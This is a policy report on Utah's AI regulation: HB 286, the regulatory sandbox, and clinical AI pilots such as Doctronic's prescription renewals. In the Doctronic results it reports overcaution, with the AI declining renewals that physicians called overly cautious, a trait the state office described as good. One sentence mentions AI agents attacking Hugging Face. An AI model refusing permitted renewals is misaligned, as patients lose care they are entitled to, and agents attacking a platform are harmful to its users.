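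Each company would have had to publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The bill defined a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors would also have needed a child protection plan. Companies would have had 15 days to report a safety incident to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives were in imminent danger. Fines would have been up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

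Companies would have written the plans themselves and would not have needed state approval before releasing models. Fiefia argued that the bill therefore didn't affect development, according to KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt visits Utah to urge regulations on 'amoral' AI companies*. The industry group TechNet called the bill "overly prescriptive and untested". The Abundance Institute, which had promoted Utah's 2024 law, objected that "severe emotional distress" to minors was too vague a term. A House committee still approved the bill 8 to 0, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026).

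Senator Kirk Cullimore, the sponsor of the 2024 law, was more doubtful. He told the Deseret News that Utah had always wanted a "super light touch" on AI development, and that HB 286 might influence how companies build future models. A poll in the same article found that more than 90% of Utah voters supported every part of the bill, but Secure AI Project and Encode AI, two groups that backed the bill, had paid for the poll.

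The White House stopped the bill. In a letter to Cullimore on 12 February, its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs said it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and called it "unfixable". The letter gave no legal reason, and officials did not offer Fiefia any changes that would satisfy them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the House majority leader then had the bill set aside on the floor, and that it never got a final vote. Cabrera's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026) reports that Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns about states legislating on national security. Schultz continued to support Fiefia's other bill, which regulated how companion chatbots treat minors.

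Conservatives disagreed about the White House's intervention. An opinion article in the Deseret News accused the administration of breaking its promise not to use the December executive order against child safety laws. The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) called the bill "measured" and noted that it created no new agency and gave private lawyers no right to sue.

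Neither R Street nor Thierer appears to have taken a public position on HB 286. Kevin Frazier, Thierer's frequent co-author, criticized Fiefia's bills as a response to "speculative fears". Thierer would probably have opposed at least the public safety half of the bill, since he argued in his 2025 plan for preemption that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence to regulate frontier models. He was less definite on child safety, suggesting that a federal working group develop common definitions for state rules.

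On 14 September 2026, seven months after the White House letter, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, asked for some of the same protections nationally. In an open letter published after AI agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, he called on Congress to require companies to report safety incidents, protect employees who raise concerns, and provide for independent evaluations of the most advanced models, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. President Trump said the same day that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

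Cox's proposal asked Congress to act, not Utah's legislature, so it was not a new version of HB 286. He and Thierer therefore agree that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. But Cox wants mandatory incident reporting, while Thierer has said only that Congress could consider new transparency requirements.

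## What Utah's program has done since 2024

Utah opened the Office in July 2024 under Zach Boyd, a mathematics professor at Brigham Young University. According to StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab*, Boyd presented regulatory mitigation agreements at the launch as one way to ease the burden on AI companies while protecting the public. By October 2026 the Office had signed at least seven such agreements. All seven concern health care, and performance figures appear to be public for only one.

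### Mental health chatbots and HB 452

The Office began with mental health chatbots, according to Axios' *Utah leads multistate push to regulate AI in health care* (2024). On 2 December 2024 it signed its first agreement, with ElizaChat, which makes an app that schools can offer teenagers for help with relationships, emotions and personal goals (TechBuzz News, 2024). A chat about emotions can drift into therapy, which requires a state license. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company would have 30 days to correct such a lapse and, in return, had to set up a protocol for passing severe cases to a trusted adult. It still had to comply with licensing law. No user numbers or results from the trial appear to be public.

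The learning laboratory's first report covered the same subject. The laboratory consulted hundreds of people who work in AI, mental health or both, according to *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence* (Cox and Busse, 2025). The report recommended limits on selling users' data and on targeted advertising, guidance for mental health professionals who use AI, and legal protection for developers who follow best practices. Legislators turned these recommendations into HB 452 and passed it unanimously in 2025. The law also requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

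HB 452 is the clearest case of the laboratory's work becoming law, but the evidence behind it came from consultation rather than the ElizaChat trial. ElizaChat had signed its agreement only months before legislators voted, and Cox and Busse credit the report rather than the trial. The law gave careful developers in general some of the legal certainty that ElizaChat had negotiated for itself, and added privacy rules that no company would have asked for in an agreement.

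The second agreement, with Dentacor, dates from May 2025, according to Government Technology. Dentacor brings dental hygiene care to shelters, recovery programs and transitional housing. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, state supervision requirements can limit how many patients mobile clinics like Dentacor's see, so the Office gave Dentacor 12 months to test an AI tool that helps diagnose problems from dental X-rays. That period ended in spring 2026 unless the Office extended it. Again, no results appear to be public.

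### How the Doctronic pilot works

Utah and Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions, signed an agreement in October 2025 and announced it on 6 January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the program the first state-approved one in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

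A renewal costs the patient $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label, and the system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it still works, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the case to a physician. The patient can also request a physician at any point.

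The system cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, but the original list covered 191 drugs, including blood thinners, antidepressants and birth control pills.

In the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which has been signed despite its title, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to treat the AI's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice. It also promises not to discipline a clinician who is involved in a renewal only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now tells the public that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched" in its clinical pilots. That claim is too strong for Doctronic, because although the standards have not changed, the state has agreed not to enforce some of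 them against the named prescriber.

As with any mitigation agreement, patients can still sue, and Doctronic must cover the state's costs if its work leads to a claim. The company has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers the AI, according to Medical Economics (2026).

Human review is supposed to decrease in three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, physicians check every renewal after the AI has sent it. In the third, they check only a sample.

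### What the first five months showed

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risks at most. Outside testers who attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

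Fuller figures followed in May 2026, covering the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports them without a patient count:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations.
- Where the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. In 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.
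- The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of these refusals and called the rest overly cautious.

The 97% figure favors the AI because a second physician could approve a renewal that the first had questioned, but nobody rechecked the renewals that the first had approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. In slides for the licensing board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the Office used a fairer standard and reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The Office had also started an independent evaluation.

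These figures are less impressive than the one in Doctronic's application to the state, which cited the company's own study of 500 urgent-care visits. In that study, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, and Utah officials said the analysis had informed their decision. But urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while a prescription renewal depends on how a patient has done on a drug over months or years. The lower agreement rate in the pilot is a good reason to test a product on its actual task.

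Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, but the Office described the system's overcaution as good in its slides. If Doctronic tunes the system that way, the published figures will no longer apply to the product patients use.

### The dispute with physicians

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the request. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also rejected the idea that renewals are routine, arguing that each one is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps.

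The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They also scolded the members for acting outside a public meeting. Physician review was a good reason not to stop the first phase. In the third phase, the state promised random checks of the AI's renewals instead, and that phase would begin only if the AI had proved safe in the first two.

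The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, worried mainly about the plan to let the AI renew prescriptions without a physician's prior approval. It wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone do not show that an AI can safely work without a physician, and that evaluators should also check whether it misses clinically significant problems. The published figures can't show whether it does, because the reviewing physicians relied on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might not know the symptom existed.

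Access to the patient's full health record would help, and on 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require it. The memo compared the pilot with ordinary US practice, which is a reasonable standard. Doctronic pointed out in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical contact. The Office's slides later listed better record access and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

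The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported suspension and doubted that even the first phase was safe. It warned that physicians under time pressure tend to approve whatever a machine recommends, so a high agreement rate may partly reflect physicians' deference to the machine. It also cited an article by the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello on AI companies that use contracts to shield themselves while patients struggle to get records of what happened. The Office has since had Doctronic clarify liability in its terms and conditions, and the Office's health care advisory group includes Mello.

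Utah can't waive federal requirements. Public Citizen noted that, according to several legal scholars, a system that prescribes by itself is probably a medical device, which would put it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the pilot can proceed because the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene.

The board did not get the suspension it sought, but its new AI working group now reviews proposals before the Office approves them. The Office also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines.

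It also made the first phase much longer. Doctronic could originally leave that phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of drugs, plus the Office's approval. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes. If the groups match those classes, physicians will have to review more than 2,000 prescriptions before the AI can renew all the listed drugs by itself.

### The pilots that followed

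Legion Health's agreement covers renewals of psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. It excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines, and the AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy justified the pilot by citing a shortage that leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate mental health care.

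On 5 October 2026, Utah announced more clinical pilots and a program of outside evaluation, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). August AI renews existing prescriptions, while Nolla Health's AI may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, though not for minors or for patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. Expect Fitness offers physical therapy assessments and exercises. Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on to the state's experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

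The relief in these pilots again concerns the state's rules on professional practice. The review stages are stricter than Doctronic's original ones.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | One physician reviews each renewal, now for 250 per drug group | One physician reviews each of the first 250 requests | Two physicians review every prescription, across hundreds of cases |
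| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed safety stop |
| Next stage | Physicians check every decision for 1,000 patients afterwards | Physicians check 1,000 requests afterwards, with over 99% agreement | Physicians review cases weekly afterwards |
| Long term | 5–10% sample each month | Random sample each month | At least 10% sample each month |
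| Results | First five months | None public | None public |

Doctronic's 91% would not have met either of the other companies' thresholds, though the companies may measure agreement differently. The Office seems to have applied what it learned from its first prescribing pilot to the next ones. It now also requires outside evaluators to vet new proposals, and independent auditors check the records of the acne and physical therapy pilots.

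### HB 320

The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 320*, which took effect on 6 May 2026 and allowed the second extension, also created the joint interpretation agreement, a new kind of contract in which a company, the Office and the relevant agency clarify how an existing state law or rule applies to an AI product. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that some companies apply because the law forbids their product and others because the law is ambiguous. The second group may only need clarification, which the state can give without waiving any law or rule.

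The act also defines a participant as anyone seeking or holding either kind of agreement. This seems to widen eligibility, since the 2024 law offered relief to companies that had already joined the laboratory. On its *Regulatory Relief Process* page, the Office now invites applications from any business or individual that uses AI, has or wants customers in Utah, and would benefit from relief.

### The November 2026 draft and the test of learning by trial

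On 24 November 2026 the Office and state representative Dave Shallenberger published draft language for the 2027 session, titled "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance". The Office describes it as "not set in stone". According to the health care site Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft divides clinical AI into three classes:

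- *Assistive* systems draft notes or suggest diagnoses, and a licensed provider decides whether to act.
- *Directive* systems act before a provider reviews the case, under an approved written protocol.
- *Integrated autonomous* systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review.

Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Review would count as meaningful only if a provider evaluated the output for each patient before the patient received it and had the power to change it. Checking a sample would not count, and neither would review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time. Doctronic's second and third phases would not meet this definition, so the company would need an agreement for as long as its AI renewed prescriptions before a physician looked at them.

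The draft would also make anyone who controls a directive or autonomous system, including its developer, liable for malpractice as a health care provider would be. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, whereas Colorado's replacement law makes each company liable only for its own share. The draft would give clinicians some protection by presuming that they met the standard of care if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed its error. Hospitals would have to record in writing, for every AI tool, which patients it is used on, who must review its output and who is responsible when it fails.

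Supporters of the sandbox expected trials to show which rules a state should drop, keep or add. So far Utah has mostly added rules. The Office lists five laws it has supported, and none removes a rule because a trial showed it was unnecessary. The draft would still require a licensed professional's review for ordinary use and allow exceptions only in the sandbox. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that sandboxes are useful because legislatures change statutes slowly, but in Utah the relaxed rules have not yet led to a permanent change.

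One reason is that the most important trial had barely reached the question at issue, which is whether an AI may renew a prescription without a physician. Seven months into the partnership, Doctronic was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal, so the pilot had tested only an AI that advises physicians. The original term ended in October 2026, and although Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as still running on 1 December, no later results appear to be public.

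The program also has only seven agreements, most of them in health care. The Office says this is because health care is so heavily regulated, and that the sandbox is open to every industry. It has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. But companies choose whether to apply, and none of the agreements concerns software that scores tenants, borrowers or job applicants.

The draft would also make the sandbox harder to end, because if legislators passed the draft but let the mitigation agreements expire in July 2027 as scheduled, clinical AI that acts before a provider's review would have no legal way to operate in Utah.
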